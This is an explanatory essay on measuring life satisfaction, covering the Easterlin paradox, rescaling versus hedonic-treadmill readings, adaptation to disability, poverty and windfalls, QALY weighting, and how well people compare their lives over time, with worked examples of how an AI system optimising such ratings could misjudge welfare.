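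The 2026 papers disagree about poor countries. Oparina and colleagues used Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. In low-income countries, income raised ratings both between countries and over time, whether or not the researchers controlled for health and social support. In rich countries, income had no significant effect once they controlled for these. O'Connor reports that the long-run link between income and satisfaction was weaker among 71 less developed countries than among developed ones, and not significant in either group. Nigeria's income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while its average life satisfaction fell.

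Part of this disagreement is about the length of time studied. Oparina and colleagues concede, in the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?*, that ten years is short for studying long-term trends. The survey question may matter too, since they used the Cantril ladder, which seems to make people think of power and wealth more than the life-satisfaction question does. Their result for rich countries comes from an analysis that holds health constant, so it leaves out part of what income achieved if higher incomes pay for better health and better health improves people's lives.

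### Two readings of a flat trend

If satisfaction ratings stay flat in a country that has grown much richer, one reading is that people feel no better because they are on a hedonic treadmill. On this view, the incomes people aspire to rise with their actual incomes, and their satisfaction depends on the gap between the two. Easterlin and O'Connor stress comparison with other people. A raise makes a woman happier if her neighbours' pay stays the same, but much less so if theirs rises too.

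The other reading is rescaling, in which people feel better but grade their lives more strictly. The Cantril ladder encourages this because its top is the best possible life for the respondent. The economist Angus Deaton called that "a shifting standard that will move upwards with rising living standards".

Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the two readings as equations:

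Treadmill: LSₜ = f(h(cₜ, c̄ₜ))

Rescaling: LSₜ = f(h(cₜ), c̄ₜ)

LSₜ is the rating at time t, cₜ is what people have, such as income, and c̄ₜ is what they aspire to. The function h turns circumstances into a feeling, and f turns the feeling into a number on the scale. The equations differ only in whether aspirations affect how people feel (the treadmill reading) or just the number they use to describe that feeling (the rescaling reading).

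In this invented example, the rating is always 5 plus income minus aspirations:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | 6 |
| Aspirations | 2 | 4 |
| Rating, on both readings | 7 | 7 |
| Feeling on the treadmill reading (income minus aspirations) | 2 | 2 |
| Feeling on the rescaling reading (income alone) | 4 | 6 |

An analyst who sees only that people answered 7 both times cannot tell whether they feel the same as before or much better. Collecting more ratings would not help, because any series of ratings that one equation can produce, the other can too. Rescaling could also explain why faster-growing countries do not gain more satisfaction, but only if people's grading becomes stricter more quickly where incomes grow faster.

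Feelings may also have stagnated for reasons unrelated to aspirations, in which case the flat ratings are accurate. O'Connor lists possible harms of growth, including pollution, congestion and weaker social ties, and notes that in China rising unemployment and welfare cuts seem to have offset the gains from growth.

### Correcting American ratings

Prati and Senik use a question Hadley Cantril asked alongside his ladder, about which step the respondent stood on five years ago. Respondents answer it in the same sitting as the question about their present life, presumably with the same scale in mind. Caspar Kaiser had already proposed using people's year-on-year comparisons to correct for rescaling, but recalled ratings show the size of a change as well as its direction, while those comparisons show only the direction.

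Prati and Senik assembled 19 American surveys from 1959 to 2008 that asked people to rate both their present lives and their lives five years earlier. In every survey, the average rating was higher for the present than for the past, and the gap averaged 0.74 points. If ratings had really risen that much every five years, the national average would have passed 10, the top of the scale, in the early 1980s, but in 1985 it was 6.42.

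The first two surveys show how the correction works. Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average in 1959 and 6.81 in 1964, but in 1964 they placed themselves five years earlier at 5.92. On the rescaling reading, 6.58 and 5.92 describe the same lives, and the numbers differ because the scale has changed. Prati and Senik consider two ways it could have changed:

- **The whole scale shifted.** The best and worst possible lives both improved by the same amount, so every life lost the same number of points. The loss is 6.58 − 5.92 = 0.66, and the 1964 rating is worth 6.81 + 0.66 = 7.47 on the 1959 scale.
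- **The scale stretched.** The worst possible life stayed at 0 while the best improved, so every rating shrank in the same proportion. The 1964 rating is worth 6.81 × 6.58 / 5.92 = 7.57 on the 1959 scale.

The raw average rose by 0.23 points between the two surveys, and the corrected one by 0.89 or 0.99.

Some of the difference could be faulty memory. Prati and Senik asked about 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and then, two weeks later, to say where they had stood two weeks before. The recalled ratings were 0.12 points lower on average. A scale is unlikely to change much in two weeks, so the researchers treat the 0.12 as memory error and assume that it is no larger over five years. Adding it to the recalled rating turns 5.92 into 6.04. The 1964 figure then falls to 7.35 if the scale shifted and 7.42 if it stretched. (Prati and Senik's tables give 7.36 and 7.43, because they start from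 an average of 6.59 for 1959–63.)

The paper's general formula for a shifting scale, equation 15, mistakenly adds the memory error instead of subtracting it, which would raise the 1964 figure to 7.59. An equation in the appendix has the correct minus sign, and the published results follow it.

Repeating the calculation for each five-year period gives a series on the scale of 1959:

| | 1959–63 | 1979–83 | 2004–08 |
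|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.59 | 6.57 | 7.11 |
| Corrected, if the scale shifted | 6.59 | 9.63 | 12.68 |
| Corrected, if the scale stretched | 6.59 | 10.75 | 17.21 |
| GDP per person, in 2012 dollars | 18,562 | 29,939 | 50,770 |

Even the small rise in the raw average is doubtful, because it coincides with changes in which survey supplied the data. The corrected average roughly doubles if the scale shifted. If the scale stretched, the average grows to 2.6 times its original level, almost as much as GDP per person. On these corrected figures, the paradox of satisfaction barely rising while incomes grew disappears.

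Raw satisfaction ratings measure feelings correctly only if people never change how they use the scale, and the corrected ratings do so only if people's feelings never adapt. Prati and Senik consider both assumptions implausibly extreme and think the truth probably lies between them.

The calculation also carries every error forward, and a single 1998 poll supplies about a fifth of the total rise in the shifting case. Memory error is less of a threat to the American result, since it would have to be about 0.8 points in every period, more than six times the estimated 0.12, to cancel the rise. But that estimate may not apply elsewhere. A similar exercise in South Africa found a gap nearly four times as large, and Prati and Senik advise against using the American figure outside Western countries.

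Age could also explain some of the gap between current and recalled ratings. Each survey drew a new sample, whose members were recalling a time when they were five years younger. If satisfaction tends to rise during adult life, people will report progress even in a country where nothing has changed. But satisfaction would have to rise by more than 7 points between the ages of 20 and 70 to produce the whole gap, so age can explain only part of it.

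### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

The correction can also lower ratings. Prati and Senik applied it to three cases where the raw averages had held steady or risen in bad times:

| | Rating before | Rating during | Change in the corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 | 7.69 | −0.59 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 | 6.72 | −0.11 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 | 4.67 | −1.40 (stretching case) or −2.00 (shifting case) |

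The raw average of Ukrainians' life ratings shows no effect from the Russian invasion. But in 2023, Ukrainians rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56, almost two points higher than the rating Ukrainians had given at the time. On the rescaling interpretation, the war had lowered people's idea of the best life available to them so much that they still rated a much worse life at nearly 5 out of 10.

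The evidence from the pandemic is weaker. The German correction relies on what people said in 2022, when they rated 2019 at 7.17 and 2020 at 6.58. Those ratings may reflect their later opinions of the lockdowns as well as how they felt at the time. The French result depends almost entirely on the memory correction, a subtraction of 0.12 estimated from Americans. Without it there is no fall, because French respondents in 2020 gave the same average rating, 6.72, to that year and the year before. The lack of reported progress is still notable, since in each of the three previous years the French had said that life was improving.

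Mental health data also support the suspicion that ratings missed something in 2020. Major anxiety and depressive disorders became about 25% more common worldwide during the pandemic, while people's ratings of their lives held steady or improved. A plausible explanation is that people judged their lives by more modest standards.

### Why the correction does not prove rescaling

The method assumes that scales change and estimates by how much, so it cannot show that they did. Easterlin had another explanation for the low ratings people give their past. He thought that they recall their old circumstances, not their old feelings, and judge them by today's aspirations. On this account, all three ratings are consistent with an unchanged scale. Americans felt like a 6.58 in 1959 and a 6.81 in 1964, and 5.92 is how they would have felt in 1964 on a 1959 income. Their feelings improved by 0.23 points,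 and the larger gain, from 5.92 to 6.81, appears only in hindsight.

Prati and Senik accept that they have not ruled this out, but they offer evidence that their correction adds information about people's circumstances. In a panel of 990 people in the UK, life events such as a promotion, a new partner or a paid-off debt explained 2.8% of the variation in how raw ratings changed over a year, and 10% to 11% of the variation in the corrected changes. Easterlin would expect the same result, though, because if people work out their past satisfaction from their past circumstances, the gap between their present and recalled ratings is bound to follow events closely.

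The estimated effect of parenthood on satisfaction depends heavily on the memory correction. In German data from the 1980s, a birth lowered parents' raw ratings by 0.15 points. After correction for a stretching scale, the effect became a gain of 0.20 points, which would help explain why people choose to have children. When Prati and Senik doubled the assumed memory error, the gain shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.08, and at five times the original error it became a loss.

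They also asked Americans whether their standards had changed. About 42% said their idea of the best possible life was higher than five years earlier, 20% said it was lower, and the rest saw no change. This is good evidence that standards move, but it does not distinguish the two readings, because aspirations rise on both. Among people whose standards had changed, the most common answer was that the best possible life had become better and the worst possible life worse. If the scale really changed that way, true satisfaction could lie outside the range between the shifting and stretching estimates, which is a problem for the corrected series.

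### Do life events still move ratings as much?

*Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, uses another test, which does not rely on memory. If losing a job hurts as much as it did thirty years ago but lowers people's life satisfaction ratings by fewer points, each point must now stand for a larger difference in feeling, just as a table measures fewer centimetres when the ruler stretches.

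Harrison used about 650,000 observations from a German survey that interviewed the same people every year from 1991 to 2022. Harrison estimated how much a person's satisfaction rating changed from one year to the next when they became unemployed, separated, lost a partner to death, started a relationship or moved in with a partner, and expressed each event's effect in later periods as a share of its effect in 1991–95. The main analysis adjusted for people's age and for how common the event was in their region and age group, because unemployment, for instance, may carry less stigma where many others are out of work.

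The average effect fell by about 35%. Unemployment lowered ratings by roughly 0.6 points in the early 1990s and by about 0.3 in recent years. If the true effects have not changed, and a life rated 0 is as bad now as it was then, today's German average of 7.4 would be about 11 on the scale of the early 1990s. The scale would then have stretched by about 1.5% a year, close to the roughly 2% in Prati and Senik's American figures. Because the two methods are so different, their similar results give some support to rescaling, although they cover different countries and periods.

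The individual events are less convincing evidence of a stretched scale. Stretching should shrink all five effects in the same proportion, but only three fell. The effects of unemployment and moving in together fell clearly, and that of a new relationship somewhat less clearly. Separation and a partner's death changed ratings about as much as before. Harrison attributes this to imprecise estimates, and the estimate for bereavement is imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of a third. But the effects that fell most may have done so because the events themselves changed. Moving in together could be less of a milestone than it was in 1991, and a lost job could be easier to replace. Harrison considers these explanations ad hoc but cannot rule them out.

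Greater wealth does not seem to explain why events move ratings less. The decline remained when Harrison controlled for people's own incomes and for the incomes of those they might compare themselves with. This also fits poorly with the usual account of rescaling, which holds that rising living standards make people grade more strictly. If the German scale has stretched, the cause may be something other than income.

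The test also cannot detect a shift of the whole scale, because moving every score by the same amount leaves the differences between scores unchanged. If the German scale shifted down by about 4 points while it stretched, people today are no happier than in 1991. Harrison's results are therefore better evidence that a point has changed in size than that Germans have become happier.

### What a system maximising raw ratings would get wrong

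If the rescaling interpretation is right, a system that maximises raw ratings would misjudge long-run change. It would count almost no benefit from decades of better health, schooling and income, and almost no harm from the invasion of Ukraine. It would also misjudge comparisons between programmes evaluated in different years. Suppose a job-placement scheme costs $30,000 and saves 100 people from a year of unemployment. The scheme produces 60 WELLBYs at $500 each if we use the effect of unemployment measured in the early 1990s, but only 30 at $1,000 each if we use the recent one. Using the recent figure, the system would drop the scheme in favour of one that an old study estimated at $700 per WELLBY, even if unemployment still hurts as much as it did in the early 1990s.

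It is safer to compare two programmes measured in the same year on people who use the same scale. A shift in the scale cancels out when the analyst subtracts one group's average from the other's, and a stretch shrinks both programmes' effects by the same proportion. The comparison can still mislead if a programme changes how people use the scale, such as a reading class that leads women to grade their own lives more strictly. Randomly choosing who attends would not remove this error, because only the women in the class would have changed their standards.

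On the treadmill reading, raw ratings describe feelings correctly, but an AI system could still misjudge its effect if it surveyed only the people it helped. Suppose 100 households receive cash and their ratings rise by 0.5 points each, while the ratings of 400 neighbouring households fall by 0.1 points each because they compare themselves with the recipients. The total gain is 50 points among the recipients but only 10 across the village.

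The two readings also differ on whether people would feel better if a system raised their ratings by lowering their hopes. If people rescale, the higher ratings would be false because nobody would feel any better. On the treadmill reading, people would feel better, so measuring feelings more accurately would not expose a fault. The objection would have to come from Sen, or from the people themselves if someone told them what the system had done.

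Maximising the corrected ratings instead would risk the opposite mistake. If Easterlin is right about memory, the correction shows a gain of at least 0.77 points from 1959 to 1964 when feelings improved by only 0.23, and a system that relied on it would pursue growth that did little for how people felt. But the recalled ratings would still show whether people preferred their lives in 1959 or 1964, by the standards they held in 1964. A designer who cannot tell which reading is right could collect both kinds of rating and investigate whenever the two move in opposite directions, as happened in Germany in 2020.

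## Do people adapt, and does adaptation discredit their judgments?

According to the treadmill reading, satisfaction stays flat because of hedonic adaptation, which means that a change has less effect on how people feel as they get used to it. A national average is poor evidence of this because many other things in a country change at the same time. Researchers have learned more from people who went through one large change, such as an accident, a divorce or a move to a better house.

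### Lottery winners and accident victims

The study that made adaptation famous is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed, and a control group of 22. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5, along with their enjoyment of everyday things such as talking to a friend or eating breakfast:

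| | Happiness earlier, as recalled | Happiness now | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 3.77 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Controls | 3.32 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims | 4.41 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The accident victims in this study rated their happiness almost a full point lower than the controls did, a statistically significant difference. The lottery winners were slightly happier than the controls, but with 22 people in each group the gap could be chance. Many writers cite the study as proof that lottery winners are no happier than other people and that paraplegics are as happy as anyone, but Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that it found neither. Writers probably misread it because the victims' average was still above the middle of the scale, which surprised people.

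The study could not have shown adaptation anyway, because researchers interviewed each person only once. The victims rated their lives before the accident from memory, at 4.41, and people who have lost a great deal may remember their old lives as happier than they were. To measure adaptation, researchers need ratings taken before the event and again several years after it.

### Marriage, bereavement and unemployment

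A German survey that questions the same people every year provides such ratings. In 2008, Clark, Diener and colleagues, in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used twenty years of it, with more than 130,000 observations, to compare people's satisfaction around six events with their own satisfaction at other times. These are the effects in points on the 0 to 10 scale, for men and then women:

| | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
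|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |
| Marriage | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.39 | 0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | 0.21 / −0.05 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| Death of a partner | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | 0.31 / 0.32 |
| Birth of a child | 0.10 / 0.20 | 0.06 / 0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
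| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.06 / 0.00 |

The unemployment row covers only people who were still out of work. Men showed little sign of getting used to being unemployed, and women showed some only after four years, though the last column is based on only 70 observations of men and 33 of women. Being laid off had no lasting effect once the analysis accounted for whether people had found another job. Bereavement hurt most at first, but its effect was indistinguishable from zero by the third year.

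The gain from marriage had also disappeared by the third year. This result is open to doubt because later research, cited in *The Half-Life of Happiness* (Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga, 2015), found large and lasting gains from marriage in the UK, Switzerland and other rich countries.

Ratings can recover because people's circumstances have changed, not because they have adapted. Men were least satisfied in the year before a divorce and women one to two years before it, but both were close to normal by the first year after it. The end of a bad marriage is a more likely explanation than such quick adaptation to being divorced. Similarly, life with a two-year-old differs from life with a newborn, so parents' falling satisfaction may reflect a new situation rather than a fading response to the old one.

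### How far people adapt to disability

Oswald and Powdthavee studied people in a British survey who were too disabled to work. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average satisfaction of 61 people with at least five consecutive years of ratings was 4.8 before they became disabled, 3.7 in the year it happened and 4.1 two years later. With the full sample, the researchers estimated an equation of this form:

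satisfaction = a·D + b·P + c·(D × P) + other influences

D is 1 if a person is disabled now and 0 if not, and P is the share of the previous three years spent disabled. The effect of disability is therefore a for someone newly disabled (P = 0) and a + b + c for someone disabled throughout (P = 1). Among people who could still manage daily activities such as climbing stairs, the estimates of a, b and c were −0.407, −0.055 and 0.266, so the effect shrank by about half, from −0.41 to −0.20. Among those who could not, it shrank by about a third, from −0.60 to −0.41. In newer British data, Poole (2022) found a similar first-year loss of around half a point on a seven-point scale for severe but short-term disabilities.

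The psychologist Richard Lucas used the same British survey and a German one, and concluded that people hardly adapt to disability at all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* quotes him as saying that "adaptation is not inevitable". In one of the surveys, he followed 679 people for an average of seven years on either side of the onset of disability, much longer than Oswald and Powdthavee's three-year window.

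Oswald and Powdthavee think the disagreement comes from the statistical methods. Their estimates compare people only with themselves in other years, while Lucas's method also uses differences between people. When they tried a method like Lucas's, they no longer found adaptation, and the effect of moderate disability grew from −0.63 to about −0.77. Comparing different people can hide adaptation if those with long disabilities were less satisfied to begin with. That seems likely here, since people who became disabled had averaged 4.8 beforehand, while people who never did averaged 5.3. But Oswald and Powdthavee admit that they could not resolve all the differences. Their own estimates are also unstable. Among people who took part every year, they could not rule out a complete recovery in satisfaction after moderate disability. Both analyses show a lasting loss of satisfaction after severe disability.

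### Falling into poverty

Sen's argument about adaptive preferences suggests that poor people's satisfaction ratings should recover as they lower their hopes. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) tested this with almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. It counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. In 8,115 spells of poverty, satisfaction fell by 0.2 to 0.3 points and mostly stayed there throughout the spell. Ratings partly recovered only among women who had been poor for five years or more, mainly because of those who became poor after the age of 60.

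The depth of poverty mattered too, since people just below the poverty line were 0.14 points less satisfied than when they were not poor, and people on half that income were 0.35 points less satisfied. Unemployment does not explain the result, because it accounted for under a tenth of the entries into poverty, and people who became poor this way recovered more than others, probably because many found work again. In a related paper, Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi report that people who had escaped poverty remained less satisfied than those who had never been poor, and that consecutive years of poverty did more harm than the same number spread out.

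This is good evidence that people who become poor as adults in a rich country continue to mind it. It is much weaker evidence about Sen's widows and underfed village women. To measure a fall in satisfaction, the researchers needed a rating from before the poverty began, so they had to leave out everyone who was already poor when they joined the survey, the people most likely to have grown up expecting little.

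### Better houses and lottery prizes

Some psychologists and economists expected people not to adapt to gains in basic needs such as shelter. Galiani and colleagues tested this in 74 slum settlements in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, where the charity TECHO provided families with one-room houses with wooden or aluminium walls, tin roofs and raised floors. A lottery decided which families in each settlement were offered a house. The houses cost just under $1,000 each, and the families paid a tenth of that.

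By the follow-up survey, families in some settlements had had their houses for about 16 months and families in others for about 24. In the 16-month settlements, the share of families satisfied with their quality of life was 26 percentage points higher among those offered a house than among those who lost the lottery. In the 24-month settlements, it was only 10 points higher. These figures exclude answers that the researchers filled in for people in El Salvador who had not responded. With those answers included, the gain still shrank by about 60%. The gains in satisfaction with floors, walls, roofs and protection from rain shrank by 41% to 55%.

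Galiani and colleagues checked whether the houses had deteriorated or the families had become poorer, and found no sign of either. Their evidence for adaptation is still weaker than their evidence that the houses helped. It comes from comparing families in some settlements at 16 months with families in others at 24 months. The charity did not choose the settlements at random, although satisfaction in the two groups had been similar before the building began. When each country was analyzed separately, the fading was statistically significant only in Mexico.

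A system that valued a house by the later ratings would count less than half the benefit it would have counted eight months earlier, even though the house provided the same shelter. Researchers should also ask these families whether they would move back into a shack of cardboard and tin. If nearly all of them refused, the fall in their ratings would be a poor reason to stop building houses.

Money can have a more lasting effect. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared Swedes who had won large prizes with similar lottery players who had not. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with no sign of fading, apparently mainly because they were more satisfied with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. So whether a windfall's effect lasts depends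 partly on whether researchers measure how people judge their lives overall or how they feel.

A different lottery decided who could migrate to New Zealand. Prati and Senik describe a 2015 study in which Steven Stillman and colleagues compared successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. The migrants' real incomes rose significantly, and they placed themselves higher than they had been before they moved. Yet their well-being ratings were no higher than those of the unsuccessful applicants. Stillman and colleagues concluded that the migrants had changed how they used the scale. It is also possible that they had come to want more, or that missing home cancelled the gain from higher pay.

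### The then-test

Health researchers use the then-test to tell such explanations apart. It works on the same principle as Prati and Senik's correction for national ratings. A patient rates her condition before treatment. After treatment, she rates her current condition and re-rates her earlier one. The difference between her two ratings of the earlier condition measures how much her use of the scale has changed, and the difference between her two post-treatment ratings measures how much she has really improved.

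Suppose a man rates his life 4 in the year he becomes disabled and 6 two years later. The researcher then asks him to rate that first year again:

| His new rating of the first year | Change in the scale | Change in how he feels |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | +2 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 |
| 6 | +2 | 0 |

In the top row he has adapted, and in the bottom row he feels as bad as ever but now gives that feeling a higher rating. Prati and Senik suggest that such rescaling could help explain why people seem to adapt partly to disability.

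Oswald and Powdthavee anticipated this objection, imagining a respondent who thinks of himself as a happy 7 "bearing in mind that I am disabled". They replied that ratings never fully recovered, which seemed inconsistent with a fundamental change in how people use the scale. But a partial change would produce a partial recovery. They also found a recovery in scores on a questionnaire about psychiatric distress. But the questionnaire asks people how they feel compared with usual, and a disabled person's idea of "usual" changes too, which makes this evidence less persuasive.

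The then-test relies on memory, as does any correction based on recalled ratings. A patient who has been through a painful operation may remember her earlier state as worse than it was, because she expects the operation to have helped. The test would then show an improvement that never happened.

It also cannot handle a change in priorities. A runner who loses the use of his legs in an accident may come to care less about sport and more about his friends. If he now rates his life 8, he may be using the scale as before and feeling as good as he says, but he is judging his life by values he would have rejected before the accident. Whether his answer should count depends on whose values a health system ought to use.

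### Patients or the public

Health economists compare treatments by quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year with an illness or disability usually gets a weight in between. One way to find the weight is to ask how many healthy years someone would accept in place of ten years with the condition. If the answer is nine, the weight is 0.9. Patients often give higher weights than people who only imagine the condition. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should fund, uses the public's weights, while Sweden's pricing agency has preferred those of patients.

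The case for trusting patients' judgments is that they know what the condition is like. Healthy people tend to picture the shock of becoming disabled and overlook the ordinary days that follow. Oswald and Powdthavee cite research that recorded dialysis patients' moods during their daily lives and found little evidence that they were less happy than healthy people.

Defenders of the public's weights reply that taxpayers fund the treatments and could all need them one day. They also worry that patients who have made the best of a bad situation will make a cure look hardly worth having. The same worry arises in court. In a simple version of Oswald and Powdthavee's model, the compensation c that restores a disabled person's original well-being satisfies

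v(z + c) = v(y) + D

where y is her income before the disability, z is her income after it, v is the value she gets from income, and D is the distress the disability causes. As D fades, c falls. If she adapts completely, c is just y − z, her lost income, and she receives nothing for no longer being able to walk. If courts exist to restore people's feelings, this is correct. Anyone who thinks that the ability to walk matters in itself will say that the court has undercompensated her for having coped well.

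Mill would have asked people who have lived both with the condition and without it. This helps only partly, because such people can disagree. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues found that former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did, even though both groups had lived with and without one. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they had coped, or the current ones had stopped noticing what they were missing.

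### Dividing a health budget

Suppose an AI system has $100,000 and three ways to spend it. It can cure a disability in five people, each of whom will live another 20 years either way. It can relieve chronic pain in 20 people, and everyone agrees that the relief is worth 0.1 a year to each of them for ten years. Or it can save three people with the disability, who will live with it for ten more years. The public gives life with the disability a weight of 0.6, and patients give it 0.9.

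| | QALYs with the public's weight | QALYs with patients' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cure the disability | 5 × 20 × 0.4 = 40 | 5 × 20 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Relieve chronic pain | 20 × 10 × 0.1 = 20 | 20 × 10 × 0.1 = 20 |
| Save disabled people's lives | 3 × 10 × 0.6 = 18 | 3 × 10 × 0.9 = 27 |

The two weights produce opposite rankings. With the public's weight, the system funds the cure and lets the three people die. With the patients' weight, it saves the three people and ranks the cure last. Disabled people therefore have something to lose under either weight, because a low weight makes their lives seem less worth saving and a high one makes their disability seem less worth curing.

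A patient who answers 0.9 still wants the cure, since she would give up one year in ten to be rid of the disability. If the system used life-satisfaction ratings instead, a patient who had adapted completely would give the same rating with the disability as without it, and the system would assign the cure no value, however much she wanted it. Adaptation, like low expectations, therefore distorts ratings more than comparisons.

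The system could also let the value of a cure change over time. In Oswald and Powdthavee's estimates, moderate disability lowers satisfaction by 0.41 points in the first year, 0.34 in the second, 0.27 in the third and 0.20 in each later year. The total over 20 years is about 4.3 points. A system that assumed the first year's loss would last would count 8.1, and one that surveyed only long-adapted patients would count 3.9. Following people from the onset gives a better figure than either, but it still measures only how satisfied they feel.

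Suppose a system used the public's weight for cures and the patients' weight for saving lives, so that disabled people did well on both. Saving a disabled person for ten years would count as 9 QALYs, and curing her for the same ten years would add 4, so her ten healthy years would count as 13 QALYs instead of the 10 that anyone else's would. Another proposal is to count every year of life saved as 1, whatever the person's health. The third programme would then score 30, and a disabled person's life would count as much as anyone's. That rule rests on a belief about equality, so neither patients' ratings nor the public's could show that it measures welfare correctly.

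## How accurately do people compare their lives?

People who have experienced two situations may still compare them inaccurately, as the disagreement between current and former colostomy patients showed. To measure the error, researchers need people who rated their lives on two dates and also compared those dates directly. A large British survey collected both the ratings and the comparisons.

### More satisfied than last year?

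Between 1997 and 2009, interviewers for the British Household Panel Survey asked the same people almost every year to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 7. Straight afterwards, they asked whether people were more satisfied than a year earlier, less satisfied or about the same. Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, set 111,894 of these comparisons, from 20,269 people, against the ratings the same people had given in the two years:

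| | Rating fell | Rating unchanged | Rating rose | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said "less satisfied" | 8.3% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 16.5% |
| Said "about the same" | 15.0% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 58.2% |
| Said "more satisfied" | 4.4% | 12.1% | 8.8% | 25.3% |
| All | 27.7% | 46.0% | 26.3% | 100% |

People's comparisons agreed with their ratings 45.6% of the time (8.3 + 28.5 + 8.8). That is not much better than the 38% we would expect from the table's totals if the two answers were unrelated. Only 7.2% of comparisons went in the opposite direction to the ratings, compared with about 11% expected by chance.

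Some of the disagreement between people's comparisons and their ratings comes from noise in the ratings. Suppose the correlation between two ratings is 0.6 over two weeks, when little has changed (about what Krueger and Schkade found), and 0.5 over a year. Real change then accounts for (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or one fifth, of the variation in yearly changes. Even a person with a perfect memory would often disagree with the change in their ratings.

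But noise and rounding should each produce false improvements and false declines about equally often. Rounding matters when, for example, someone moves from 5.1 to 5.4 and answers 5 both times. In fact, people reported improvements that their ratings did not show twice as often as declines that their ratings did not show (16.5% against 8.2%).

The direction of the mismatch also depended on how satisfied people were. For an employed, married woman of average age and income who rates her life 6 in both years, Prati and Senik estimate a 34% chance that she will say she has become more satisfied and a chance of under 5% that she will say she has become less satisfied. If she rates her life 3 in both years, the chances are almost exactly reversed. The published version, *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* (2022), adds American data and reports the same pattern among more than 60,000 adults in four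 countries.

This would badly mislead an AI system that judged its work by asking people whether their lives had improved. If it did nothing for 100 women at 6 and 100 women at 3, it would conclude that it had helped the first group and harmed the second. Asking similar people the system had not served would expose the mistake. Even then, the comparisons might exaggerate a real benefit, because a programme that made people more satisfied might also make them remember their earlier lives as worse than they were.

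### Bad memory or a moving scale?

Prati and Senik treat the mismatches as errors of memory, and say openly that this assumes people use the satisfaction scale in the same way every year. Caspar Kaiser (2022), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, starts from the opposite assumption. He also uses British panel data, but he trusts people's memories of whether their satisfaction has changed and takes a mismatch as a sign that they now use the scale differently. Both readings can explain the same answers:

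| | If memory is at fault | If the scale has moved |
|---|---|---|
| She rates her life 6 in both years and says she is more satisfied | Nothing has changed, and she remembers last year as worse than it was | Her life has improved, and she now grades it more strictly |
| He rates his life 3 in both years and says he is less satisfied | Nothing has changed, and he remembers last year as better than it was | His life has got worse, and he now grades it more leniently |

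Kaiser finds that whatever raises or lowers people's satisfaction usually moves their grading standards in the same direction, and that unemployment and widowhood have especially strong effects. If so, ratings understate the harm these events do. If a man's rating falls from 5 to 4 when he loses his job, while his standards fall by half a point, he has lost 1.5 points. Correcting for this rarely changed the sign or statistical significance of Kaiser's results, so conclusions about which events hurt people seem safe, though conclusions about how much they hurt are less so.

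The two readings can be combined. In their reconstruction of American ratings, Prati and Senik attribute most of a similar gap to the scale and only a little to memory. A third possibility is that a cheerful person says "more satisfied" to mean that life is good, without thinking about last year.

*Why you should measure subjective changes* (Kaiser and Prati, 2025) tested whether direct comparisons or changes in ratings are more useful by checking both against events in people's lives. In the British panel, events such as childbirth, divorce and a new job explained more than 5% of the variation in direct comparisons, over ten times as much as they explained of the changes in ratings. In a new survey of 1,006 British adults, a longer list of 30 events explained about four times as much. People who said they had become more satisfied with their income were earning £350 a month more than a year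 earlier, and those who said they had become less satisfied were earning £80 less. Changes in ratings of financial satisfaction were much more weakly linked to earnings.

These results show that direct comparisons contain a good deal of information about people's circumstances, but not that people remember how they felt. Someone who has lost a job may reason that she must be less satisfied than last year and answer accordingly. Kaiser and Prati consider this concern reasonable, so they asked about satisfaction before events.

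Sonja Köke and Grischa Perino found a related difference in three representative surveys. When people said whether life had become "better" or "worse", their answers showed no sign of adaptation to unemployment or to changes in income. Only the changes in their ratings did. This could happen if unemployed people's standards fall while their feelings stay low. But it could also happen if they recover slowly, since someone who feels very slightly better each year may keep answering that nothing has changed.

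More of the same data cannot show whether the mismatches come from bad memory or from people using the scale differently than they did a year earlier. To test this, researchers could remind a random half of respondents what they had been doing and feeling a year earlier, for instance by showing them their own diary entries, but not their old ratings. The reminders should reduce the mismatches if bad memory causes them, but most should remain if people have started using the scale differently. Researchers could also ask people every year to rate something that does not change. A lower rating than last year's would mean that the person has started rating more strictly.

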